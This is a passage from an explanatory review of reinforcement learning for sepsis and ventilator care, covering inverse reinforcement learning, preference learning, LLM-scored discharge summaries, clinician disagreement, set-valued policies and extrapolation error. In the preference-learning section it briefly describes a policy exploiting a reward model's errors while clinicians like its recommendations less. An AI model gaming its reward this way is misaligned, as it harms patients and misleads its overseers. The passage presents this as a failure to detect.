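Like cloning, this method takes no extra time from clinicians and still learns from their habits. One advantage is that its short list of weights is easy to inspect. If a weight rewards rising lactate, or changes sign when designers repeat the calculation with another hospital's records, the program has probably learned something about local practice instead of a clinical goal.

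### Demonstrations of uneven quality

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that one goal explains all the records. Islam relaxes this assumption in steps, using records from CCHS, the Mayo Clinic and the Boston database to learn treatment decisions for preventing septic shock.

The simplest program fits one reward to all the records. Another sorts the records into groups with different rewards, to allow for clinicians with different goals. THEMES splits each patient's record into periods, because a clinician who is stabilising a patient at noon may be trying to withdraw drugs by evening. HALIDE adds a quality score for each record so that the program learns more from better care.

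The table shows how well each program reproduced clinicians' decisions, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Program | Records used | CCHS | Mayo | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | Better-quality only | 0.549 | 0.560 | 0.628 |
| Grouped rewards | Better-quality only | 0.626 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| THEMES | Better-quality only | 0.725 | 0.622 | 0.845 |
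| THEMES | All | 0.679 | 0.622 | 0.858 |
| HALIDE | All | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.874 |

Letting the goal change during a stay improved the predictions at all three sites. The value of ranking records by quality is less clear. At CCHS, training THEMES on the lower-quality records as well reduced its score from 0.725 to 0.679, and HALIDE's ranking recovered less than half of the loss. HALIDE scored highest on the Boston data, but its lead over THEMES was 0.016, and both scores varied by about 0.11 between runs.

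The quality score comes from a model that predicts patients' outcomes, so a patient who recovers despite poor care can make that care look skilful. Islam acknowledges that the ranking may reflect clinicians' experience and the mix of cases they see.

Islam's latest program, CCHAL, is designed to find the individual decisions that mattered. Among patients who started at similar risk, it compares the treatments given in similar states in records with good and bad outcomes. It gives a decision more weight if the treatments differ and less if they are the same. CCHAL beat every earlier program at CCHS and Mayo, and roughly tied with the best one on the Boston data.

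Matching patients by their initial risk does not account for what happens later. Clinicians raise the norepinephrine dose when a patient is dying, so high doses are common in the last hours of records that end in death. Comparing the matched patients could mark these doses as critical mistakes even if they were the right response.

All of the clinical scores measure agreement with clinicians, so as evidence they have the same main weakness as cloning. The dissertation's only live test was in a classroom. The policy learned from students' demonstrations and intervened only when a student's choice differed from its own. Students with this policy scored higher on the final test than students who got exercises in expert-designed formats without adaptive guidance. The policy also overrode students less than half as often as one trained to maximise a reward on a much larger set of records. This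 shows that learning from a few demonstrations can work outside stored data, though a student's wrong answer is far easier to observe and correct than a wrong dose.

### Asking clinicians which patient did better

In preference learning, a clinician picks the better of two courses of treatment, A and B. The program gives each course a total reward, R, and assumes that the chance of her picking A depends on the difference:

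P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

If the two rewards are equal, the chance that the clinician prefers either option is 50 per cent. This is the Bradley-Terry model from statistics, which chatbot developers use to train language models on people's ratings.

Two patients survive septic shock. Patient A goes home after nine days with working kidneys, and patient B leaves after three weeks on dialysis. If the program's current estimates are R(A) = 2.0 and R(B) = 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the program predicts a 0.69 probability that a clinician will pick A.

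If she picks A, the program raises R(A) and lowers R(B), each by a step size times the remaining error of 0.31. With a step size of 0.5, the new rewards are about 2.16 and 1.05, and the predicted probability that she picks A rises to 0.75. If she picks B, the error is 0.69, so the correction is more than twice as large. The rewards become about 1.66 and 1.55, and the probability falls to 0.53. Over many comparisons, the program adjusts a neural network that assigns a reward to every state and treatment, so it can also score treatments for patients whose options no clinician has compared.

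Only the difference between the two rewards matters, since adding 10 to both would leave the predicted probability that a clinician prefers A unchanged. If nine clinicians in ten prefer A, the learned rewards differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, whether A is vastly better or only slightly but obviously better. This difference therefore measures how reliably clinicians choose A, but a policy that trades one benefit against another will use it as a measure of how much A is worth.

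When a clinician compares two whole courses of treatment, her preference doesn't show which decision made the difference, so the program has to infer that from many comparisons. She also knows how both patients fared, so she may prefer a reckless treatment that happened to work over a careful one that failed.

Collecting comparisons takes clinicians' time. At three minutes each, 1,000 comparisons take 50 hours. Designers should set aside some comparisons to test whether the reward model predicts choices it was not trained on, and show some pairs to the same clinician twice. If she reverses her choice in a fifth of the repeated pairs, no reward model can predict her choices reliably. After training, clinicians test the policy by comparing its recommendations with ordinary care. If the reward keeps rising during training while clinicians like the recommendations less, the policy is exploiting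 the reward model's errors.

Researchers must also choose whose preferences to collect. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study, includes conflicting labels from patients and providers, whereas most researchers in this field ask only clinicians or ask nobody directly.

### VentPilot

VentPilot, published by Lee and colleagues in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. They trained it on recorded stays and incorporated intensive care doctors' preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) sets out the results. The study included 4,296 adults: 3,002 for development, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital for internal validation, and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic for external validation.

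Lee and colleagues measured concordance, or how closely patients' care matched VentPilot's recommendations. Patients with closer matches had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in the Seoul validation cohort and 3.1 more at Mayo, after weighting to make the groups more comparable. A separate estimate of the policy's value from the same kind of records also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians.

The result held up in a hospital in another country, which hasn't been shown for most systems in this field. But no doctor had used VentPilot's advice to treat these patients. The intensive care researcher Azra Bihorac, who publishes Nonalgorithmic, cautions that the patients whose treatment most closely matched the advice may simply have been easier to treat, a doubt that also applies to the AI Clinician's result. Weighting can correct only for recorded differences. Bihorac, whose group works on such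 methods, considers the results promising enough to justify a clinical evaluation, which Lee and colleagues also call for.

Ventilator-free days are also a mixed measure, combining survival with time on the ventilator. Researchers usually count the days in a 28-day period on which a patient is alive and off the ventilator, and give zero to anyone who dies. If survivors average 20 such days, a 5-day difference between groups could come from a mortality gap of 25 percentage points, with no change in survivors' time on the ventilator, or from faster weaning.

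These comparisons also don't show what the doctors' preferences contributed, because both test VentPilot against ordinary care. To isolate the effect of the preferences, researchers would have to train the same system without them and compare the two policies, preferably by having doctors who took no part in the training judge the recommendations blind.

### Preferences taken from discharge summaries

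Tan and colleagues avoid the cost of collecting comparisons by using documents that doctors write anyway. Their reward, which correlated better with days free of organ support than the usual sepsis rewards did, came from the discharge summaries of patients at the Boston hospital. A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the patient's course:

| Score | Course of illness |
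|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid or possibly preventable decline |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe, unresolved complications |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The program then paired patients with different scores and treated the higher-scoring patient as preferred. The language model also rated, from 0 to 1, how informative each summary was about sepsis treatment. Tan and colleagues weighted each pair by the gap in scores multiplied by both ratings. If the ratings are 0.9 and 0.8, a pair with scores of 5 and 3 has a weight of 1.44, and a pair with scores of 5 and 4 has a weight of 0.72. They also required rewards to differ more for pairs with a larger gap in scores.

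The labels combine the judgement of the doctor who wrote the summary, the researchers who wrote the scale, and the language model that applied it. No clinician compared any of these pairs. Three clinicians checked the model's scoring by scoring 150 summaries themselves. They agreed with the model almost as closely as with one another (0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement), which is good evidence that the model applied the scale as clinicians would. But part of this agreement is easy to achieve, since any reader can tell whether a patient died, and that alone separates scores of 1 and 2 from the rest.

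The check does not cover the scale itself, which ranks a long death with persistent organ failure above a rapid one. The researchers chose this order because some rapid declines might have been preventable, but a policy trained on these scores may also gain reward by prolonging the treatment of a patient who cannot recover. Many clinicians and families would reject that preference, and more accurate scoring would not remove it.

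Another difficulty is that a discharge summary covers the whole hospital stay, while the treatment record covers at most 72 hours around the start of sepsis. If a patient recovers from shock but has a stroke two weeks later, her low score counts against the fluid she received on the first day. The relevance rating should reduce this problem, and dropping it weakened the reward's correlation with days free of organ support from 0.48 to 0.44. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients as a control, the correlations nearly vanished.

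They then trained a policy on the reward and measured how far each patient's actual doses were from its recommendations. For each standard deviation of extra distance, patients had 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, the strongest link among the rewards they compared. Their odds of death were about 1.6 times as high, nearly the same as for a policy trained on death alone. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

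Tan and colleagues describe these results as associations, and one of them is partly built into the measure. Patients whose care was further from the policy's recommendations received much more fluid and vasopressor, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment. But the policy mostly recommends little or no treatment for less severely ill patients, so any of them who received high doses are far from its recommendations by definition, whether or not they needed those doses.

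This method requires few resources, and it uses doctors' descriptions of aspects of recovery that laboratory values don't capture. Clinicians can check whether it has failed by reading the records of pairs of patients whom the reward ranks in the opposite order to their survival or kidney recovery. They should also compare summaries by different doctors for similar patients, because a cheerful writing style could raise the reward.

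### Learning from accepted and rejected advice

Once a system is making recommendations, each clinician's response to them is new information. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes an approach in which a clinician's override is evidence that the recommendation was wrong, and the program uses it to update the reward. The paper contrasts this with the AI Clinician's approach, in which a clinician who departs from the learned policy appears to be making an error.

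In *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a system of language models that proposes a ventilator mode and settings. Fixed rules check the proposal for safety, and the clinician then accepts it or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the system revises only the part of the plan that the clinician objected to.

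When a clinician accepts a recommendation, the system updates a profile of her preferences in 12 categories. These include whether she prefers small or large adjustments, whether she prioritizes oxygen levels or lung protection, and whether she prefers to wait when data are incomplete. The update uses a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that uses only the immediate response to a choice, not its later consequences.

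The researchers replayed stored records and measured how well the system predicted the next change clinicians had made. The average squared error was 0.102 with the preference profile and 0.128 without it. Clinicians who reviewed 100 rounds of recommendations rated the full system 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.89 without the profile. The number of rejected proposals also tended to fall over 100 rounds with one clinician.

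These results show that the system learned its users' preferences, but not that it chose better settings. Li and colleagues define regret, which the system should minimize, as the number of rejected proposals in a round. A system that always correctly predicted what the clinician was about to do would have no regret, yet it would add nothing to the care she gives. If she habitually sets breaths too large, the profile will make the system more likely to propose such settings, within the limits of the safety rules.

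*Learning from Disagreement* also aims to make overrides rarer as recommendations come to reflect clinicians' judgement. But overrides also become rarer when clinicians are tired or trust the system too much to check it. A hospital can tell these explanations apart by occasionally including a recommendation with a known error in a simulated case. If clinicians now accept errors they used to reject, the fall in overrides may be partly due to fatigue or too much trust.

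This approach requires a review of every recommendation and sometimes a long wait. Li and colleagues' system took an average of 305 seconds per round on a single consumer graphics card. A five-minute wait is acceptable for a routine adjustment but too long when a patient's oxygen level is falling.

### Asking only when the program is uncertain

A system can reduce this work by consulting a clinician only about difficult cases. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, combine this idea with a digital twin, a model that predicts how a patient's condition will change after each treatment. They train five networks to estimate action values and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree.

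For each treatment, the program divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by the size of their average. It takes the largest result among all the treatments, applies the tanh function to keep it below 1, and asks an expert if the answer is above 0.2. Here is an invented case with two treatments:

| | Norepinephrine | Fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Network 2 | 64 | 50 |
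| Network 3 | 66 | 45 |
| Network 4 | 62 | 60 |
| Network 5 | 68 | 40 |
| Average | 64 | 45 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| Deviation ÷ average | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The larger ratio is 0.25, and its tanh is 0.24, so the program queries the expert. But all five networks rank norepinephrine first, and their estimates differ only in how much worse fluid would be, so the expert's answer is unlikely to change the treatment.

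Dividing the standard deviation by the average also makes referrals depend on where zero lies on the value scale. The program refers a case to an expert when the average value is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, but not when they are 80 and 15, although the estimates are much further apart in the second case. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, the rule therefore tends to refer patients with roughly even chances. That may be a sensible use of experts' time, but adding 100 to every value would change which cases are referred without changing the ranking of treatments.

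The more serious limitation is that the networks can all make the same error. In the earlier example where averaging blood pressure made norepinephrine look harmful, five networks trained on the same rows would all learn that mistake. With enough patients, their predictions would agree closely, and the program would never request a clinician's input. Measuring disagreement therefore helps detect a shortage of data, but not an error that runs through all the data.

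Qin and colleagues tested the system on simulated patients with ten measurements and five possible treatments. After 1,000 steps, they made new patients about 22 years older to imitate a change in a hospital's population. The system sent 13 per cent of steps to an expert for labelling, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for four other learning methods under the same rule. A separate set of safety rules checked every treatment. All five methods passed every check, so measured safety did not vary with the number of labels requested.

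The query rates may not be fairly comparable, because the systems may have processed different numbers of steps. The system with the lowest rate collected 1,620 labels, while a standard deep Q-network, which made queries at 15 per cent of steps, collected 920. If the labels came only from these queries, the system with the lowest rate processed about 12,400 steps and the Q-network about 5,900.

A previously trained outcome model, not a clinician, supplied the labels the program asked for, as Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026) explain in a follow-up, *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*. The same model provides the rewards for training the policy, so the simulated expert adds no information beyond what the reward model already contains. The experiment therefore tests how often the program asks for labels, but not whether a clinician's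 answers would improve it.

The follow-up also used the records of 587 patients with ovarian cancer, where the query rate rose to 40 per cent. Specialists reviewed the system's reports and found its recommendations generally plausible, but they did not provide the labels.

In a 20-bed unit with one decision per patient every four hours, staff would face about 16 questions a day at the 13 per cent rate and 48 at the 40 per cent rate. With hourly decisions, they would face about 63 and 192. In the version for real use, clinicians enter both a treatment and the outcome they expect, which is only a prediction. Entering both takes more thought than accepting or rejecting a proposal.

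The program saves up uncertain cases and sends them to clinicians in batches, choosing a varied set so that the answers cover more kinds of patient and each question yields more information. But an answer may come too late for the patient whose case prompted the question, so a hospital would need a separate, immediate alert for urgent decisions.

A program may rarely query clinicians because it has learned well or because its networks make the same mistakes. To find out which, a hospital has to have clinicians review a random sample of the cases the program did not flag. If they object to these recommendations about as often as to the flagged ones, the program's rule for flagging cases is no better at finding errors than random selection.

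## What to do when clinicians disagree

Clinicians often disagree about whether a recommendation is right, so designers have to decide whose answer the program should learn from. That depends on why the clinicians disagree. One may have made an error, such as misreading a chart. They may expect the same results from each treatment but value those results differently, or work in hospitals with different resources. Or nobody may know which treatment works better. Designers should remove errors from the training data. But if they keep only one answer in the other cases, they may impose one clinician's priorities on every patient or make a recommendation seem more certain than the evidence justifies.

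### How far intensive care doctors differ

Hospital records are a poor guide to disagreement, because each doctor treats different patients. Surveys that ask about practice in general have a similar problem. *Current use of vasopressors in septic shock* reports a survey in which 68 per cent of doctors guided vasopressor treatment mainly by blood pressure and 21 per cent by signs of organ function. The doctors may have interpreted the evidence differently or had different patients in mind. Giving every doctor the same case rules out a difference in patients.

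In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) tested how well 94 physicians, most of them intensive care specialists, agreed on diagnoses. Each read five invented cases, including how the illness ended, and chose between septic shock, three milder categories and none of these. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.29. It was only 0.11 without a deliberately obvious case that nearly everyone called septic shock. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34 per cent diagnosed septic shock and 30 per cent chose none of the categories. Doctors who were strongly confident in applying the definitions agreed no better (0.28). Clinicians therefore disagree even about which patients belong in a sepsis dataset.

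Clinicians also disagree about treatment. Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) surveyed 550 American critical care clinicians for *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management*, using cases in which details such as blood pressure varied at random. If the patient had already received one litre of fluid, 82.5 per cent would give more, compared with 17.5 per cent after five litres. After two litres they were divided, with 61 per cent choosing to give more and 39 per cent choosing not to. Fewer than 5 per cent of the clinicians invited took part, so the split among all clinicians could be different.

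Doctors also differ when they can examine a simulated patient. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, asked 19 intensive care doctors to prescribe an hour's fluid and norepinephrine for mannequins simulating patients with sepsis. Before the doctors saw any AI advice, their fluid rates differed from the group's average for the same patient by a mean of 217 mL per hour. Over four hours that comes to nearly 870 mL, enough to move a patient from the lowest of the AI Clinician's five fluid levels to the highest.

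### Finding the reason

Little of this disagreement seems to come from ignorance. Rhee and colleagues collected 172 explanations from doctors who had decided that a patient did not have severe sepsis or septic shock, and only one misstated the definition. Nearly all the others were matters of judgement, such as whether the patient had an infection. Yet *Learning from Disagreement* describes research that identifies poor decisions by comparing each clinician with the consensus, which counts every minority view as an error.

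Habit and local rules explain some of the variation. Munroe and colleagues asked clinicians what mattered most in deciding whether to give a vasopressor through an ordinary drip instead of a central line. About half named their personal practice, and 29 per cent named hospital policy. In *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, Gad, Elgazar and Laudanski (2025) gave 83 intensive care staff two cases to manage over seven days and found three styles of treatment. Thirty started fluid and vasopressors early, 21 kept to fluid and antibiotics, and 32 quickly added many treatments. The groups did not differ on most of the psychological traits measured, such as optimism, but they did differ in professional role. Physicians made up 28 per cent of those who quickly added many treatments, compared with about 60 per cent of the others.

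To find out why clinicians disagree about a case, designers can show it to them again some weeks later, as in preference learning. A reversed answer suggests an error. Designers can also ask each clinician what they expect to happen under each treatment. If the clinicians predict the same outcomes but choose differently, they differ in values or resources. If they predict different outcomes, they disagree about what works, and a trial may settle the question.

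### When a trial finds no winner

*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, ARISE FLUIDS, which compared giving more fluid with starting a vasopressor earlier. The investigators randomly assigned 1,000 adults in emergency departments at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland to one of the two strategies for 6 to 24 hours. All the patients had blood pressure that was still low after at least one litre of fluid, and lactate above 2 mmol/L. In the vasopressor group, doctors stopped giving fluid to raise blood pressure and started a vasopressor at once, with small extra doses of fluid if necessary. In the fluids group, they gave as much as another litre within an hour and further half-litres as needed, and added a vasopressor later if the pressure stayed low.

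| | Vasopressor group | Fluids group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 481 | 482 |
| Median fluid in 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, to day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid on the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 76.5% | 67.8% |

The difference in days alive and out of hospital between the two strategies was 0.0, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to 2.7. The trial was much less precise about deaths. The risk ratio was 1.14, but its interval (0.85 to 1.54) allows for anything from 15 per cent fewer deaths with early vasopressors to 54 per cent more. None of the planned subgroups clearly did better with either strategy. Among patients with lactate of 3 mmol/L or more, the early vasopressor group had 2.0 fewer days alive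 and out of hospital, but the interval ran from 6.9 fewer to 1.6 more. A learned policy might still find smaller groups that benefit from one strategy, but the trial's subgroup results don't clearly suggest which patients those would be.

The choice can still matter for individual patients when average outcomes are equal. The investigators randomised fewer than half of the 2,080 eligible patients they found. According to Morgenstern (2026), in *ARISE FLUIDS*, patients were left out mainly because they clearly needed fluid or had conditions, such as heart failure, that limit how much they can safely receive. The result applies to patients for whom doctors thought either strategy was reasonable.

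Because the effect on survival is uncertain for those patients, the choice can depend on values and resources. A hospital with few intensive care beds has a reason to prefer fluid, and a patient who already struggles to breathe has a reason to prefer the vasopressor. The oedema figures may exaggerate the difference between the treatments, since staff knew which one each patient was getting.

### How averaging and maximising hide a disagreement

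Suppose five clinicians would give a patient two litres of fluid and no norepinephrine, and five others would give norepinephrine at 0.20 µg/kg/min and no more fluid. A program that predicts a dose on a continuous scale usually minimises the squared error. For x litres of fluid, the total squared error is 5(x − 2)² + 5x², which is smallest at x = 1. The same calculation gives 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The program therefore recommends half of each strategy, which none of the ten clinicians chose.

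Each side would object to the compromise. Clinicians who prefer to give fluid first worry that a vasopressor may reduce blood flow to some organs by narrowing underfilled vessels, as Critical Care Reviews explains. Clinicians who prefer the vasopressor would object to the litre of fluid they meant to avoid, and to a vasopressor dose that may be too low to maintain blood pressure. The mixture may do no harm here, since many patients in both ARISE FLUIDS groups received both treatments. But the program arrived at it by averaging, without any evidence that it works.

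A program that chooses between fixed treatments avoids averaging clinicians' choices, but it can still mix their strategies over time. If clinicians split 60 to 40 between two strategies and the program samples from that split independently at each of three decisions, 28 per cent of patients stay on one strategy (0.6³ + 0.4³) and 72 per cent switch at least once. The program can avoid these switches if the state shows which strategy the patient is already on.

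Preference learning fails differently from inverse reinforcement learning. Both turn a 60 to 40 split for fluid over norepinephrine into a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, but in preference learning the gap is in reward, and a policy that maximises reward picks fluid every time. Among 1,000 such patients, the clinicians would have given fluid to 600 and norepinephrine to 400, while the policy gives fluid to all 1,000. It would make the same recommendation if the split were 51 to 49, a gap of 0.04, or 99 to 1, a gap of 4.6.

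The policy also depends heavily on who is on the panel. If designers draw five clinicians at random from a profession split 60 to 40 against norepinephrine, there is a 32 per cent chance that most of the five prefer it, and the policy would then recommend it for everyone.

### Separate labels, weights and abstention

Designers can keep each clinician's labels separate, learn a reward from each set, and compare the resulting policies to see where they differ. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) shows how much disagreement merging the labels can hide. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated the severity of the same 60 cases on a five-point scale, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38. The researchers trained a model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive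 care database. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.26.

Two consultants were among the most consistent, as measured by how well a model could reproduce their ratings, yet one put 37 per cent of the cases in the middle category and the other put 3 per cent there. They seem to have applied different standards with equal care, and a majority vote would have erased that difference.

*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) calls a recurring pattern in a clinician's decisions a "clinician practice phenotype". To identify one, researchers have to compare decisions about similar patients. Otherwise, a doctor who sees sicker patients will appear to prefer aggressive treatment. Separating the labels by clinician also leaves little data for each one, since 1,000 comparisons divided among 11 clinicians is about 91 each. Grouping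 clinicians with similar styles helps, provided the same groups appear in new cases.

Designers can give more weight to the experts they consider more reliable. Sylolypavan and colleagues tested a version of this that counted only the votes of consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well. They scored the results against whether patients left intensive care alive or died within the next hour. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The selective vote scored 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a vote of all 11 consultants.

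This is a large gain, but reproducible ratings aren't always good ones. A consultant who gave every patient the same rating would be perfectly reproducible, while one who noticed something outside the six recorded measurements would look erratic. With five hours of readings per patient instead of one, the correlation between reproducibility and performance on new patients was 0.64 for one set of cut-offs and −0.51 for another. Weighting by confidence isn't safe either, since the confident doctors in Rhee and colleagues' survey agreed no better than the rest.

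Weighting clinicians' votes can reduce the effect of errors, but it can't resolve a difference in values. Doubling the votes of the 40 per cent who prefer norepinephrine turns a 60 to 40 majority against it into an 80 to 60 majority for it, and a policy that always chooses the option with the most votes then gives norepinephrine to every patient.

A program can also abstain, making no recommendation when experts are divided or the estimated values are close. This avoids false certainty, but it withholds help in the cases where doctors may most want it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 doctors who treated simulated sepsis patients. Before seeing any AI advice, they wanted a senior or second opinion in 40 per cent of cases. Abstaining also discards useful information, because a program that can't separate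 the best three of 25 treatments may still have good evidence against the other 22.

### Recommending a set of treatments

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, keep that information by recommending every treatment that is nearly as good as the best. Their set-valued policy includes treatment a in state s if

Q(s,a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s)

V*(s) is the value of the best possible policy from state s, and ζ (zeta) is the fraction of that value designers would give up for more choice. The rule works only when V*(s) is positive.

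The clinician will choose again at later steps, and she may not choose the best treatment then. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate Q(s,a) as if she will always take the worst treatment still in the set. In this invented example, the best value is 80 and ζ is 0.05, so a treatment needs at least 76:

| Treatment now | Value if later choices are the best | Value if later choices are the worst allowed | In the set? |
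|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine | 80 | 77 | Yes |
| Low doses of both | 79 | 76.5 | Yes |
| One litre of fluid | 78 | 75 | No |
| Neither | 60 | 58 | No |

A simpler rule that used the first column of values would also have included the litre of fluid. Under that rule, small losses can add up. A clinician who gave up 5 per cent of the remaining value at each of 14 decisions could end with only 49 per cent of the best value (0.95¹⁴). In a test on a simple grid puzzle, Tang and colleagues found that the simpler rule exceeded the agreed limit even when ζ was below 0.04, while their own rule stayed within it.

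Treatments that count as "near-equivalent" can still differ in how many patients survive. On the AI Clinician's reward scale, ignoring the discount, a value of 80 means that 90 per cent of patients survive and 76 means that 88 per cent do. A ζ of 0.05 can therefore allow two extra deaths per 100 patients. Clinicians should know this figure when they choose ζ.

Tang and colleagues applied the method to 20,940 sepsis patients from the Boston database, largely following the AI Clinician's design. A critical care physician helped them redefine the fluid levels. With ζ at 0.05, the method recommended more than one treatment in half of the states. The patients' actual care scored 73.1. Under two methods of estimating value from the records, the best single policy scored 91.6 and 92.2. The set-valued policy, with the choice spread across each set, scored 84.3 and 89.7. Offering a choice therefore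 lowered the estimated value by about 8 per cent under the first method and 3 per cent under the second.

Many of the sets made clinical sense, grouping similar volumes of fluid or similar vasopressor doses. But some grouped very high doses of both with no treatment at all. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference. The records may also have included too few such patients to tell the options apart. Advice to give either very high doses or nothing doesn't help a doctor much, so clinicians should review the sets before anyone uses them.

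The sets were larger for healthier patients, which Tang and colleagues attribute to treatment mattering less when a patient is stable. Part of this pattern comes from the rule, because a 5 per cent margin is 4.5 points when the best treatment's value is 90 but only 1 point when it is 20. Tang and colleagues chose a percentage deliberately, since a loss that is tolerable in a stable patient could be devastating in a sick one. However, the rule fails for the very sickest patients, for whom even the best treatment has a negative value. If that value is −40, the threshold is −38, and no treatment meets it. In those states, the algorithm went back to learning from the single best treatment.

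The rule also ignores how uncertain each value is. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the set larger when the recommendation is more ambiguous. One of its methods extends abstention to more than two treatments. Another adapts conformal prediction, a technique that enlarges a set until it contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Conformal prediction is harder to apply to treatments than to diagnoses because no record shows which treatment would have been best for a patient. The paper also replaces Tang and colleagues' worst-case assumption with a model of how clinicians choose from the set, so the accuracy of the estimated value depends on the accuracy of that model.

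Recommending a set of treatments leaves the hard choice to the clinician, who turned to the program because she was unsure. Two doctors can still treat the same patient differently, and a tired one may take whatever is at the top of the list. But a single recommendation doesn't reliably make doctors' decisions more alike either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for sepsis cases with and without suggested doses. Their prescriptions became more alike when the suggested dose was below the usual one, and more varied when it was above.

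The set also excludes the treatments that look clearly worse, and the choice among the rest often depends on facts the reward leaves out. A clinician choosing between fluid and a vasopressor knows whether an intensive care bed is free and how well the patient is breathing. The program can show the estimated difference in survival and the main side effects beside each option. If she has no reason to prefer one, the hospital could ask to randomise such patients between the options and learn from the results. This would take time, since ARISE FLUIDS needed four years to enrol its 1,000 patients.

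## Policies that exploit gaps in the data

Whether a program recommends one treatment or a set of them, it relies on estimated values. These estimates are least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and a program that searches for the highest value often chooses one of them.

### Why rarely tried treatments look best

Suppose clinicians usually gave patients in a certain state the same treatment, and 320 of the 400 who received it survived. Clinicians also tried 20 other treatments on three patients each. Each of these 20 treatments has a true survival rate of 60 per cent. The probability that all three patients given one of them survive is 0.6³, or 0.216, so about four of the 20 will show 100 per cent survival. The program will recommend one of these four instead of the common treatment, which shows 80 per cent.

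The AI Clinician's scale runs from −100 for death to +100 for survival. On this scale, the program estimates the value of the recommended treatment at 100, but its true value is 20, compared with 60 for the common treatment. For every 100 patients who got the recommended treatment instead of the common one, 20 more would die.

The 20 estimates are right on average, but picking the highest one introduces error because it favours treatments whose few patients happened to do well. Adding treatments or states makes this worse because each combination of state and treatment then has fewer patients. The AI Clinician had 18,750 combinations (750 states and 25 treatments) and learned from roughly 191,000 four-hour blocks of patient data. The average was about ten blocks per combination, but many had fewer because clinicians favoured certain treatments.

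A policy's recommendations can depend on chance, so that small changes in design alter them. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted sepsis patients into 100 states and learned a policy. They then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on 26 per cent of treatment choices. Some of the disagreement may be between treatments of nearly equal value, but a clinician can't rely on advice that changes this easily.

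Neural networks add another source of error, because they assign a value even to treatments that no patient received. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. In one of their tests, two programs learned at the same time and from the same records how to move a simulated robot, but only one controlled it. The program in control did much better in every trial, because it could try the movements it overrated and correct its estimates.

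In another test, an offline program learned only from an expert controller's records and soon chose movements that the expert would not have made. Records of excellent care have the same weakness because they contain few examples of bad treatment for a program to learn from.

### Sepsis policies that withheld treatment

Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. As in the earlier hyponatraemia example, the records contained no comparable untreated patients, and the program selected an option with an unknown result over one with a known bad result. Confounding by severity, covered in the next section, made the aggressive treatments look even worse.

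Missing treatment options can also distort a policy. When the researchers let a program decide only when to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options.

These were the researchers' own test policies, but Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician itself in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They rebuilt the system with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients from the Boston database who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. They estimated the value of their best policy at 40 and that of the clinicians' policy at between 15 and 20. Yet their policy recommended no treatment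 for one patient whose mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of hours 20 to 35.

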